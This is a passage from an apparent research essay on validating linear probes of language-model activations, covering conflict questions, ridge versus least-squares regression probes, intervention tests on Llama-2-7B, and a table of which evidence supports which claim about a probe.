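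The model may also lack the information to answer many conflict questions, so a score near 100 out of 200 might reflect that gap rather than a fault in the probe. As Hai and Li point out for bias probes, a null result is informative only if the test could have detected the signal.

One remedy is to use conflict questions where the model shows elsewhere that it knows the answer. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements come close to this, because the models very likely knew where Paris is but still favoured a false ending to the sentence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) controls difficulty differently, using two versions of each problem that are identical except that one contains a wrong intermediate answer. A probe can't separate the versions by detecting how hard the problem is. But a probe that detects these inserted errors may still miss the model's own mistakes.

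Ignorance can't easily explain a score near 0, although a probe for the model's beliefs could produce one.

### Decoding and use

Even a probe that passes all these tests may read something the model never uses. In some work that Belinkov reviews, researchers removed the information a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance dropped. High probe accuracy didn't always go with a large drop, though Kumar and colleagues' result makes such removals hard to interpret.

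Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the fitting method itself can produce a probe that decodes well but has almost no effect on the model. They studied regression probes, which predict a number. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to 0, and ridge regression uses a positive value.

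Suppose one component has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2, and another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the second component dominates the direction even though it barely varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.48 and 0.01.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's birth years. They trained probes on the activation at the end of each name, using 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. To test a direction, they copied the component along it from one person's activation into another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. They compared the probes with a direction trained directly on the results of such interventions.

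| Direction | Decoding error | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression, with λ chosen by intervention | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Intervening with the probe that had the lowest decoding error left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Intervening with the ridge probe roughly halved that error. The ridge probe's direction was 26° from the one trained on interventions, compared with 85° for the least-squares probe.

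Testing the probes on new data would have revealed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe. The same test would not have revealed it in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. There, the least-squares probe's error on new data was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but steering with the least-squares probe had almost no effect.

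These results cover one language model and probes for numerical targets, while correctness probes are mostly logistic or differences of means. But they fit Sadeghi and Becker's finding about steering and the difference of means, because a larger penalty λ moves the ridge direction towards the difference of means when the label has two values. In Llama, too large a penalty made the intervention worse again, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. Yu and colleagues used validation data, without interventions, to choose the penalty for their BBQ and SafetyBench concentration probes.

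A mass direction might also control the model's answers very well, so a researcher testing a correctness direction has to intervene on conflict questions too and check that the correct answer becomes more likely.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a model produce a probe's score and which produce the next token. Disabling the parts that contributed only to the next token changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases and left the probe's score almost unchanged. The two sets of parts were less separate for truthfulness. This could mean that truthfulness probes partly read the coming answer, or that the model uses a representation of truth when it chooses its answer.

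### What a probe's user may claim

Each kind of evidence in the table supports a different claim, provided the probe has also passed the tests in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on new questions from the same dataset | The score predicts this label on questions like these |
| A clear lead over shuffled labels, random directions and a text-only classifier | The activations contain usable information about the label beyond what the text classifier found |
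| Good accuracy on both aligned and conflict pairs, with checked labels | The score reflects more than the measured rival |
| The same result on other datasets and answer formats, and after changes to the rival alone | The score follows something more general that behaves like the concept in these tests |
| Interventions that favour the correct answer on both kinds of pair | The direction affects the model's answers in the way the concept predicts |

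Even the last row doesn't establish that the probe reads the concept, because another rival could pass the same tests. Klein therefore treats such results as necessary but not sufficient for naming a probe after a concept. A researcher who has reached only the first row can still report a useful probe and name it after what it predicts, such as "ARC-Challenge answer labels" instead of "truth".
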